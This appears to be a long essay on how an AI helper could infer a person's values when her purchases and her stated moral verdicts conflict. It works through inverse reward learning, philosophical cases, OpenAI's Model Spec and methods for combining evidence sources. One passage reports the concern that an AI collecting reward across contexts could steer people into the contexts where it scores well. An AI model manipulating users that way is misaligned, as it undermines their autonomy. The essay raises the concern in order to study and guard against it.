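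For any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward function, including Boltzmann's, an arbitrarily small error about behavior can produce an error close to 1. For example, if someone who is almost indifferent between two boxes chooses free-range 50.1% of the time, and the observer's model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the observer infers the opposite preference. That mistake would do the person little harm, because they hardly mind which box they get, so the scale can make an error look worse than it is.

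When actions affect what happens later, even a tiny mistake about how much people discount the future can produce an error of 0.5 or more. These are worst cases, and they assume almost any reward function is possible. Ruling some out in advance might give better guarantees, but only if the true one is not among them. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining demonstrations with other data, which in Nora's case brings back the problem of how much weight to give each source.

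*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favorable guarantee. If a reward function close to the person's own explains their behavior, the inferred reward function works about as well in new settings as the person's behavior does, apart from the usual errors from limited data. That is useful if the person is a skilled driver. But if Nora cares about hens and makes mistakes when she shops, the reward function that explains her purchases values her concern at €0.60 instead of the true €4.20, and a helper who learned from her shopping would repeat her mistakes.

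A more cautious method is to keep every reward function that the evidence allows and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The observer first has to turn each piece of evidence into a constraint on the reward function, then keep only the functions that satisfy every constraint. If Nora's purchases mean that her concern is below €2 and her verdict means that it is above €2, no reward function satisfies both. The observer then has to loosen at least one constraint, and the data don't determine which.

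If the observer assumes only that neither the pull nor the approval is negative, Nora's concern lies between €0.60 and €4.20. Buying her free-range eggs at an extra €2 leaves her at most €1.40 worse off, while buying cage eggs could leave her €2.20 worse off, so free-range is the cautious choice. If free-range eggs cost only 50 cents more, they would be the better choice under every account, and the helper wouldn't need to know the weights. But at €2, the cautious choice depends on the limits the observer assumes for her concern. If the observer also assumes that it is at most €3, cage eggs leave her at most €1 worse off and become the cautious choice.

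### Where the normative assumption enters

Inferring values also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about a person's values or planning that observation alone can't supply. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further premise. People often agree about when someone is making a mistake, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions.

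Some of the disagreement about Nora is factual. If she misreads labels, almost everyone would call that an error, and an experimenter could measure how often she does it. But suppose she reads the label, thinks of the hens, feels reluctant to part with €2 and takes the cage box. One analyst thinks the reluctance stops her from acting on her values. Another thinks it is part of her values, because it shows how much the money matters to her. They could agree on everything that happens in her head and everything she will ever buy or say, and still disagree about how much her purchases should count.

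The assumption can enter through the grounding function, when the analyst decides whether the shopper's statement "buying cage eggs is wrong" stands for the purchase she wants, the standard she thinks should govern it, or the approval she gets for saying so. It can also enter through β. An analyst who regards her purchases as lapses will give them a low β, and one who regards her verdict as empty talk will give the verdict a low β. Giving both the same β is no more neutral, because it still fixes their relative weight. Finally, the assumption can enter through an anchor, if the analyst decides in advance that one kind of evidence reveals her concern.

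Otherwise, the choice between the accounts depends on the prior. Each thing Nora does or says is as probable under one account in the table as under any of the other three, so an observer who starts out thinking the first is three times as likely as the last will still think so after watching her make a million trips to the shop.

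## Arguments for trusting conduct and for trusting endorsement

No amount of data about Nora can show which account of her is correct, so an observer needs some other reason to prefer one. For moral matters, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four kinds of answer. Some would rely on what people do, and others on what people endorse on reflection. A third group would discount conduct or judgment only where there is independent evidence of error. A fourth denies that a single set of values underlies both.

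Each answer corresponds to a setting of the model with two distortions. In that model, Nora's concern for hens equals €0.60 plus any pull toward the cage box. It also equals €4.20 minus any approval she gets for condemning cage eggs.

| Answer | Setting | Nora's concern | Eggs to buy at an extra €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust conduct | No pull in the shop | €0.60 | Cage |
| Trust endorsement | No approval for her words | €4.20 | Free-range |
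| Discount known errors | Measure the pull or the approval separately | €3.00 if the pull is €2.40 | Depends on the measurement |
| No single set of values | No shared concern | €0.60 in the shop, €4.20 in her judgments | The model doesn't say |

### The case for conduct

When Nora pays €2 more for eggs, she gives up whatever else the money would have bought. If she doesn't like the eggs, she can choose differently next week. Her opinions aren't corrected this way, because she can condemn cage eggs for years without learning what it would cost her to live by that opinion. In the electric shock experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people who made the choice with real money kept far more of it than others said they would keep when the choice was hypothetical.

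This argument is strongest when the person who makes a choice bears its consequences. A shopper who buys bad-tasting eggs finds out when she eats them, but if she gives less weight to hens' welfare than she would want to, she never finds out, because the consequences fall on hens she doesn't see. Real money and repetition therefore correct Nora's judgments about taste and price more than her judgments about hens.

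A different argument, from moral philosophy, concerns people whose principles are worse than their behavior. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in Mark Twain's novel in which Huck is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi on a raft. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience torments him, because he has been taught that he is helping to rob Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but loses his resolve when Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tells them the man is white. He believes he has acted weakly and wrongly.

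Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all support his conscience. Jim's owner never did Huck any harm, and Huck could have told somebody. Against these reasons he has only a feeling that slows him down and then makes him sick. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) summarizes this view as saying that a triumph of sympathy over morality may be a good thing, but is also a triumph of irrationality over reason. If so, Huck's behavior is better than his principles only by luck, and observers have little reason to expect the same of other people.

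Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that Huck's time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. His reluctance is then a response to a good reason that his principles leave out. Arpaly gives a similar account of a student who is convinced she should finish her chemistry doctorate but becomes restless and unhappy, and leaves. The student thinks she is being irrational, but she may have been responding to real signs that the program was wrong for her. If Arpaly is right, conduct can reflect reasons a person can't yet state. An observer would then treat Huck's verdict as evidence of the norms he grew up with, which Tan and Ong's model separates from a person's own desires.

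But we can tell that Huck acts better than he judges only because we know that slavery is wrong. An observer with no view about slavery would see someone who lacks the will to do what he believes is his duty. Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler spoke of mass murder as a painful duty and praised SS men who carried it out while keeping their human feelings. Unlike Huck's, his conduct matched his judgment, so a model with only those two sources would assign high confidence to its estimate of his values. The signs of conflict were nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a divided mind. The model would need another likelihood to use these symptoms, because they are neither conduct nor verdicts.

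Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, but he doesn't think sympathy should always prevail. For example, he thinks a mother may be wrong to keep a doctor away from her sick child because she can't bear its screams. So neither principles nor sympathies can be given a fixed weight.

Nora's case is also the reverse of Huck's, since her principles are kinder than her conduct. The argument from Huck's case supports trusting her purchases only if, when she shops, she responds to something her verdict leaves out, such as how tight her family's budget is.

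### The case for endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and also want to stop taking it. The first wants to act on his desire to stop, while the second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. If both keep taking the drug, an observer who trusts conduct will assign them the same values. Frankfurt thinks this misses the difference between them, because the first addict has sided against his craving.

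Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and it's unclear why it should have more authority than the rest. He holds that a person's values consist in their judgments about what is worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may have a strong urge to hit the opponent in the face with the racket, yet see nothing good in doing it. Conduct shows how strongly a desire moves someone, but on Watson's account that can differ from how much they value what they desire.

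Frankfurt and Watson give verdicts a different role from the one they have had so far. A person's endorsement determines which of her motives count, and her conduct helps to measure them. Suppose only concern influences what Nora says, and her €3.60 pull toward the cage box consists of €2.40 of habit and €1.20 of reluctance to spend money on animals. If she disowns both, a helper should act on a concern of €4.20. If she disowns the habit but stands by the reluctance, the helper should subtract €1.20 and act on €3.00.

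Self-interest can distort conduct, which is another reason to trust endorsement on moral matters. We don't let judges hear cases in which they have money at stake, and Nora has money at stake whenever she buys eggs. At her kitchen table she can consider the hens without having to pay for the eggs. But she may still want to think well of herself or impress whoever is listening, so she isn't disinterested there either.

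What Nora tells an interviewer may not be an endorsement. If she buys eggs 50 times a year and chooses cage eggs 40 times, she saves €80. Once she knows this, she might repeat her verdict or decide that the money matters more than she thought. Either answer would be better evidence of what she stands by than her first one.

The same test can apply to conduct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends modeling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention (resource rationality). Such a model gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. If Nora reads the labels and orders free-range eggs online on a quiet evening, that purchase should count for more than a box she grabs on her way home. An observer who trusts reflection therefore doesn't always have to trust what people say over what they do.

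Reflection can also leave a bad principle unchanged. After Huck misleads the men hunting for runaways, he thinks about what he did and realizes he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. It never occurs to him that nobody can own a person, because the only morality he can imagine is the one he was taught.

Watson later acknowledged, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that his account had a gap, because people can fully embrace a course of action without judging it best. Nora might enjoy being thrifty, feel no wish to change, and still think the hens' interests matter more. It would then be hard to say whether her thrift is a temptation or one of her values.

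### Discounting errors we can find

Both of the first two answers trust one source in advance. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, instead list conditions under which people's choices are less likely to reflect their real interests:

- they accept a default instead of actively choosing
- the choice is complex
- they have little experience of it
- someone is marketing to them
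- the costs and benefits come at different times

Some of these may apply to Nora. Her usual box is close to a default, and egg labels can be confusing. She has plenty of experience with eggs, though not with how hens live. But the list covers only errors in choices, so an observer who relies on it alone will find reasons to discount her purchases but not her words. A fair comparison would need a similar list for verdicts, which might include wanting to impress an audience, being asked a leading question, and not knowing what the alternative costs.

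What we count as an error also matters. Citing Beshears and colleagues, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) mentions environmental constraints and trade-offs with other values as reasons people's actions may not match their values. These reasons should be treated differently. If the free-range shelf is empty, Nora's purchase is uninformative, but if she chooses cage eggs to save money for her children, the purchase reflects two of her values and how she weighs them.

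Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more formal method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Before applying this rule, the analyst can exclude choices for which there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, American visitors to London sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way. The analyst can exclude these choices as evidence of what the visitors want without knowing their deepest values.

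Applied to all ten of Nora's purchases, the rule gives no ranking, because she buys each kind of eggs some of the time. Suppose the observer learns that she read the labels only on the two trips when she bought free-range eggs. The rule then excludes the other eight purchases and ranks free-range higher. If she read the labels on all ten trips, there is nothing to exclude on those grounds, and the rule still gives no ranking. The rule also makes no direct use of her verdict, because calling a purchase wrong isn't a choice between boxes.

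In the model, this approach estimates the pull or the approval from evidence outside the dispute, such as Nora's coffee purchases. It handles misread labels and habits well, but it can't determine whether a clear-headed reluctance to pay for hens is an error.

### Asking the person which source to trust

An observer could let Nora decide. Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem about values and errors, develops a version of this idea in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019). His proposed method starts with partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make when they imagine how things might go. These often conflict, so the method combines them using the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences and about how to resolve conflicts between them. A default procedure covers whatever the meta-preferences leave open.

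A helper who lets Nora say which evidence to trust isn't imposing an outside theory of her values. She might say, "When I'm in the shop I lose sight of what matters, so go by what I tell you." Or she might say that her purchases are a better guide because she tends to exaggerate when she talks about animals.

But her answer is another verdict. Suppose 90% of shoppers who care about hens would say "go by my words", and so would 90% of shoppers who condemn cage eggs to please others. Her answer is then equally likely under both accounts, so it doesn't help the observer choose between them. Asking whether she really means it won't help either if the same wish to please influences that answer.

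Conduct can also contain a meta-preference. Suppose Nora says that helpers should go by her words, but she has set her grocery app to reorder whatever she bought last. Observers who trust words will take her statement as confirmation, and those who trust conduct will take the app setting as confirmation. Both positions are internally consistent, and her meta-preferences don't decide between them.

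In the reverse case, Nora says that people should judge her by what she does, but she has set the app to choose products that fit her stated principles. An observer who trusts either her words or her conduct should then switch to the other, so neither position is stable. Meta-preferences settle on their own which source to trust only if her words and conduct both support trusting the same one.

Frankfurt answers the regress by arguing that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that questions about still higher desires become pointless. That may describe how it feels to make up one's mind, but an observer still has to recognize when someone has done so. Armstrong's default procedure ends the regress in practice, but its designer then makes the choice that Nora was supposed to make, at least in the cases her meta-preferences leave open.

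People may also be poor judges of which source represents them better, as Ellis and Huang's participants were. Asking them can still help. Most would probably agree that a choice based on a misread label shouldn't count, and Nora might find it easier to answer a general question about habits before anyone mentions eggs. Meta-preferences could settle many small conflicts even if they can't settle this one.

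### No single set of values underneath

The first three answers assume that Nora has one true level of concern, whether or not anyone can find it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. When evidence shows that people don't choose rationally, economists often treat the departures as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach pictures a person as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, and that psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent.

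A familiar example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The customer may have made no logical mistake and have no false beliefs, since seeing the cake first may make it more appealing. Correcting every error in the customer's reasoning might therefore still not show which dessert they "really" prefer. Likewise, Nora may care more about money when she is holding her purse and more about hens when someone asks about them.

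Defenders of purification usually reply that they don't need an inner agent. To say that Nora would have chosen differently with an accurate label, we only have to predict how the actual Nora would respond to it. This reply works well for errors of fact but less well for the cafeteria, where correcting the error seems to require already knowing which order of desserts is right. Also, not all defenders of purification hold the view that Infante and colleagues attack. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had criticized their paper, doesn't fully endorse that view.

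Infante and colleagues would rather help people make their own choices than satisfy their corrected preferences. A shop can do this by stocking both kinds of eggs with clear labels, but someone doing Nora's shopping can't, because they have to choose a box for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the basis of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favor. A reward function reduces all three to one number. It also implies that people can always weigh their values against each other, but some options may be too different to compare. Someone deciding whether to stay in a poor democracy or move to a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good.

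They propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, tries to weigh those standards against each other, and then decides. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes fails. In this model, Nora could judge the hens' suffering and the €2 the same way in the shop and in conversation, but weigh them against each other differently.

An observer might respond by giving Nora one reward function for shopping and another for talking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system which collects reward across contexts has an incentive to steer people into the ones where it scores well. If it scores higher when Nora is shopping, it may keep her away from conversations about hens. They suggest leaving contexts unranked, so that the system does its best within each one but has no preference about which context Nora is in.

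Yet their remedy for human error looks rather like purification. They like resource rationality partly because it ties preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Infante and colleagues would question whether there is only one way Nora would then act. Resource rationality can explain why she saves time by reaching for her usual box. But if she has read both labels and thought about the hens, more thought may not change how much she minds paying €2.

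Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that reward functions can work for narrow choices that involve no sharp practical or moral dilemma, such as buying groceries. Whether this exception covers Nora's case depends on whether buying eggs is a moral matter for her. Her verdict suggests that it is, although her purchases suggest that it's routine.

For wider uses, they would align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected help to agree on those standards. This may work well where a profession already has shared norms. But people would still have to decide what a good assistant should buy for Nora, which is the question we started with. They would have to answer it by giving verdicts, some as hard to interpret as hers, and they might disagree about whether the hens' interests count at all.

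### What the answers disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about what values are. If they are dispositions to act, Nora's purchases are part of her values as well as evidence of them. If they are commitments, she can fail to live up to them without giving them up, just as breaking a promise doesn't release someone from it. But a commitment that never changed what she did, or even made her feel guilty, would be hard to distinguish from mere talk. An observer who thinks of values as commitments should therefore also check whether Nora regrets her purchases, tries to change her habit, or asks someone else to shop so that she won't give in.

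People also disagree about what someone expresses when making a moral judgment. When Nora says that buying cage eggs is wrong, she may be expressing a preference or a belief about what anyone ought to do. One way to tell is to ask her whether buying them would become acceptable if she stopped caring about hens. If she says yes, her judgment looks like a preference, and it makes sense to compare it with her purchases. If she says that buying them would still be wrong and she would have become callous, her judgment looks more like a belief.

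If Nora's verdict expresses a belief about what is right, the model needs a separate variable for it. One number would represent how much she cares about hens and another how much she thinks people ought to care, and her verdict would mainly be evidence about the second. Whether a helper should act on that belief depends on how much she wants to do what is right, even when she doesn't feel like it. A belief can also be false, so other people's arguments would bear on her verdict in a way they don't on her taste in eggs. A high β for what she says would mean only that she reports her belief faithfully.

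Finally, how much the four answers matter depends on the aim. A shop that only wants to predict Nora's next purchase can ignore them, but someone who wants to serve her has to choose among them. Someone who wants to improve her needs an outside standard, such as the judgment that slavery is wrong. The two arguments for trusting conduct therefore support each other less than they seem to, because the one from real stakes is about finding out what a person wants, while the one from Huck is about a person who does right without believing it is right.

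Serving and improving a person may overlap if the person wants to improve. Bennett writes that he accepts everything in his own morality but is sure that some changes would improve it and that he would be glad of them afterward. If Nora feels the same, a helper who treats her present verdicts as final isn't fully serving her. But the helper can't assume that she would welcome the changes the helper favors.

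### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI faces this choice with the AI models behind its products. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants those models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that instructions don't cover. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. In the terms used here, an instruction gets a high β, but other evidence can sometimes outweigh it.

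An instruction falls between conduct and a verdict. If Nora tells an assistant to order free-range eggs, she is using words, but she will pay €2 more as a result. She can also give the instruction when she isn't in a hurry or standing at the shelf. The instruction therefore avoids some weaknesses of both sources, which is a good reason to give it more weight than a past purchase or a casual remark.

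However, this doesn't always settle what to buy. If Nora asks for free-range eggs, the assistant should order them, even though she has bought eight boxes of cage eggs. If she asks for her usual groceries, she is asking for what she normally buys, which includes cage eggs. If she just asks for eggs, without saying which kind, the assistant has to use other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Nora's receipts and her remarks about hens could both be part of that context.

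The Spec also covers verdicts that people haven't reached yet. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model is supposed to consider how a user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think. For example, someone might regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has already made. The model can therefore let its prediction of what Nora would endorse influence what it says to her, without overriding what she asks for.

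OpenAI defends following instructions partly by appealing to human autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a strong reason not to let a model improve people as it sees fit. But putting Nora's instruction above the verdict she would reach on reflection still isn't neutral, because it gives her present choice priority over doing what she may believe is right. Minimizing harm is also one of the Spec's five values, so if harm to animals counts, the hens' interests might matter to the model whatever Nora wants.

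Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email may be one of these easy examples, since most people can guess that the sender will regret it. It's much harder to guess whether Nora would change her shopping or her opinion after thinking it over.

The behavior of OpenAI's models also differs from what OpenAI writes. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an earlier OpenAI model gave people's written instructions only about as much weight as their past choices.

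## Acting while the conflict is unresolved

An assistant that shops for Nora has to choose a box of eggs, whether or not anyone has settled how much her purchases should count as evidence of her values. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a similar case in which Alice says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A program that learns from her words becomes confident that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she wants cake. Perhaps she praises toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and gives in to cake in weak moments. At least one program is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask what a robot should believe, without first working out which one, so that it can be useful now and still serve Alice once it knows more.

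### A confident answer that neither source supports

Multiplying the likelihoods, the usual way to combine sources, can go badly wrong here. Suppose Alice might also want pasta, and the robot starts out treating the three meals as equally likely. Going by her words alone, it would put toast at 93.99%, pasta at 6% and cake at 0.01%. Going by her choices alone, it would swap the figures for toast and cake. Multiplying gives

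Toast: 0.9399 × 0.0001 = 0.000094

Pasta: 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036

Cake: 0.0001 × 0.9399 = 0.000094

Once the robot rescales these products to add up to one, it is 95% sure that Alice wants pasta, even though neither source made pasta likely. Multiplication favors pasta because it is the only meal that neither source nearly rules out. All three products are tiny, which is a sign that something is wrong with the model, but the rescaling hides how small they are.

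The same thing happens with amounts of money. Suppose an observer estimates Nora's concern at €0.60 from her purchases and €4.20 from her verdicts, each with a bell curve whose standard deviation is €0.30. Multiplying the curves gives a bell curve centered on €2.40 with a standard deviation of €0.21. The observer is now more certain than either source alone would justify, but of a figure many standard deviations from both estimates.

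Multiplication is sometimes reasonable. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes two forecasters, one with strong evidence against the first of three outcomes and the other with strong evidence against the second. A softened form of multiplication puts 94.6% on the third outcome. That is sensible if both forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. In Alice's case, we already know that at least one source is not calibrated.

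### Four requirements

Nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. The robot has to do something useful now, keep learning, and avoid steps that would stop it from using what it learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four requirements for its combined beliefs:

- Every combination of the two sources' weights should remain possible, since one source may be right about price and the other about hens.
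- Every trade-off between those of the two sources should remain possible.
- Where both sources lead to the same behavior, the combined beliefs should lead to it too.
- The behaviors that the two sources favor should be about equally common, so that neither wins just because its numbers are bigger.

The paper illustrates the trade-offs with flights. Alice can pay $1 for a nine-hour flight, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant takes to mean that she values an hour at $9. Her past bookings suggest that she values an hour at about 11 cents. The first figure favors the $9 flight, and the second favors the $1 flight. But the $2 flight is best if she values an hour at between 25 cents and $1.33, and the $6 flight is best between $1.33 and $3. The assistant should keep all four flights as options and check with Alice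 before it books.

The robot has to act when what people do agrees with what they judge right, and this limits how much it can doubt. If it doubted everything, it would never carry out a task such as baking a cake. But both sources can be wrong even when they agree, and the robot will not discover the error if it treats their agreement as settled.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It blends the behavior that the two sources recommend instead of blending their numbers:

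1. Draw a random share between 0 and 1, say 30%.
2. Simulate a set of episodes, each with a 30% chance of following the first source's reward function and a 70% chance of following the second's.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning, with a Boltzmann model of choice, to find the single reward function that best explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new shares. The collected reward functions are the robot's combined beliefs.

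In the environment where the robot ran its simulations, every reward function it collects produces a blend of the two original behaviors. If both sources lead the robot to wash dishes with soap, every blend does too. No blend does worse than the worse of the two sources, judged by Alice's true values. This last guarantee is modest, because it also holds if the robot picks a source at random.

The blends can also be strange. In the flight example, the simulated trips would mix the $1 and $9 flights and almost never include the two in between. Scoring flights by price and hours can put both extremes on top only if high prices and long hours count as good, so the method would infer that Alice likes both. With only these four flights, the robot would do no worse than follow one of the original recommendations, but it would book a nine-hour flight for $9 if an airline added one.

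A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates episodes from every combination of the two sources' weights. In two of the four combinations for the flights, an hour is worth $1, so the simulated trips now include the $2 flight. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so twenty such features give over a million.

The table compares both methods with five simpler ones. Agreement is strong if the method preserves any aspect of behavior that the sources share, medium if it does so only when their whole behavior is the same, and weak if it also requires every combination of weights to produce that behavior.

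| Method | Keeps all combinations | Keeps trade-offs in between | Acts on agreement | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | No | No | Medium | No |
| Multiply two bell curves | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted averages of the two | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of all combinations | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| All combinations, equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
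| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

The bell curves pass the first two tests on something of a technicality, because a bell curve never reaches zero. If the curves are narrow, as in the example of Nora's concern, they leave negligible probability for the original answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the methods in a simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. It picks the action with the highest value of

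expected score − λ × average loss of future score.

The loss is the drop in what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. A larger λ makes the robot more cautious. The penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, so the robot can start a recipe and stop just before the step that closes off an option.

In one test, one source scored cake at 3, the other scored toast at 3, and both scored pasta at 1. The robot using MIRD made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. The robot using MIRD-IF left the flour alone, because under one combination of weights cake and toast are worth nothing and pasta is the best meal. Which robot did better depends on whether both sources could be wrong about their favorite meals at once. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count this test as a success for MIRD by one requirement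 and for MIRD-IF by another.

When both sources favored cake, the robot baked one under every method except multiplying the bell curves. That method left a 22% chance that people dislike cake, which was enough to stop the robot. When one source scored toast at 1 and the other scored cake much lower, adding the reward functions always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at keeping both meals possible, though under them the robot sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

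These results come from one small kitchen, and the experiments did not include asking questions, where keeping intermediate trade-offs should help most. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for a robot that has to act and MIRD-IF when it matters more not to rule out the true values.

### Weakened likelihoods and mixtures

Statisticians have simpler ways to handle a source they don't fully trust. One is to raise its likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

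P(values | evidence) ∝ P(values) × P(words | values) × P(purchases | values)^η.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". At η = 0 the purchases have no effect, and at η = 1 the formula is the ordinary product rule. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2023) uses the formula to add health records to a clinical trial. There are many more records than trial results, but the records may be biased because patients chose their treatments for reasons the analyst can't see.

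Lin and colleagues choose the η that gives the best predictions, which they can do because random assignment makes their trial trustworthy. Nora has no such trial. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) also recommends setting η by an outside criterion, such as predictions on test data, rather than by ordinary Bayesian updating. But Nora would still have to decide whether the test data should be purchases or remarks. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) also proves that one recently proposed check can't tell different values of η apart, even in a standard statistical model.

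A mixture makes a different assumption, that one source is right and the other should be ignored:

P(values | evidence) = w × P(values | words) + (1 − w) × P(values | purchases),

where w is the probability that the words are the source to trust. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, describe a mixture as a logical "or" and a product as a logical "and". The difference matters for Alice's meal:

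| Rule | Toast | Pasta | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| Multiply with both likelihoods at η = 0.5 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| Mixture with w = 0.5 | 47% | 6% | 47% |

Weakening both likelihoods makes the robot less sure of pasta, but pasta remains its best guess. Only the mixture keeps both answers supported by evidence, so it is the better default when the sources strongly favor incompatible answers. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that the last two rules always give the true answer at least the geometric mean of the probabilities the sources give it. If Alice wants toast, that guarantees toast a probability of only about 1%.

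An analyst can also allow for each source being unreliable separately:

P(evidence | values) = (1 − ε) × P(evidence | values, reliable source) + ε × P(evidence | unreliable source).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Nora shops purely by habit, buying cage eggs on eight trips in ten whatever she values, and a 10% chance that her verdict is a coin toss. The probability of high concern is then 22%, compared with 0.7% when the observer trusts both sources and counts all ten trips separately. The analyst still has to decide how an unreliable shopper behaves. If she picks boxes at random instead of by habit, the probability is only 5%, because a random shopper would seldom buy so many cage eggs.

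Reward learning has taken up these ideas only in part. Baur and colleagues' method from 2026 still multiplies the likelihoods of its feedback types. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one reward function from several people's comparisons, together with a trust value α for each person:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (score of A − score of B))).

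This is the Boltzmann formula, except that β, here called α, can be negative. An α near zero gives a person's answers almost no weight. A negative α reverses their answers, so even someone who is consistently wrong provides information. In simulations where most people were reliable, the method correctly distinguished right from wrong about 99% of the time.

The method needs that majority because reversing the reward function and every α leaves all the predictions unchanged. Nora's words and purchases disagree, and with only two sources there is no majority. The method could treat her words as accurate and her purchases as reversed, or the other way round. Either choice would also imply that she consistently says or does the opposite of what she values, which is a much less plausible explanation than habit or politeness.

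An assistant can be more selective and doubt a source only on certain points. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot detects from the demonstrations which features the teacher handled poorly. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, but discards what it learned about the person and asks about that instead. In simulations, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. For Nora, an assistant could keep what her receipts show about brands and box sizes and discard what they show about hens. But it would need evidence that she wasn't thinking about the hens, beyond the fact that she bought cage eggs.

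### What a question is worth

Doubt is useful to the assistant mainly because it can ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard rule from decision theory:

value of asking = expected value after the answer − value of acting now − cost of the question.

In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, language models that followed this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule depends on both the stakes and the assistant's uncertainty, so it justifies more questions about a diagnosis than about an animal in a guessing game.

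On a single trip, buying free-range eggs instead of cage eggs gains Nora €1 if her concern is high and loses her €1 if it is low. If the two are equally likely, both boxes have an expected gain of zero. An assistant that first learned which was true would buy free-range half the time, gaining €1, and cage the other half, losing nothing. Learning this is therefore worth €0.50. In general, it is worth €1 times the probability that the assistant would otherwise buy the wrong box.

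| How the assistant combines the evidence | Probability of high concern | Worth of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, with β = 1 for everything | 0.7% | Under 1 cent |
| Allow each source a 10% chance of being unreliable | 22% | 22 cents |
| Mixture with w = 0.5 | 37% | 37 cents |
| Multiply, with both likelihoods at η = 0.1 | 38% | 38 cents |
| Ignore the evidence | 50% | 50 cents |

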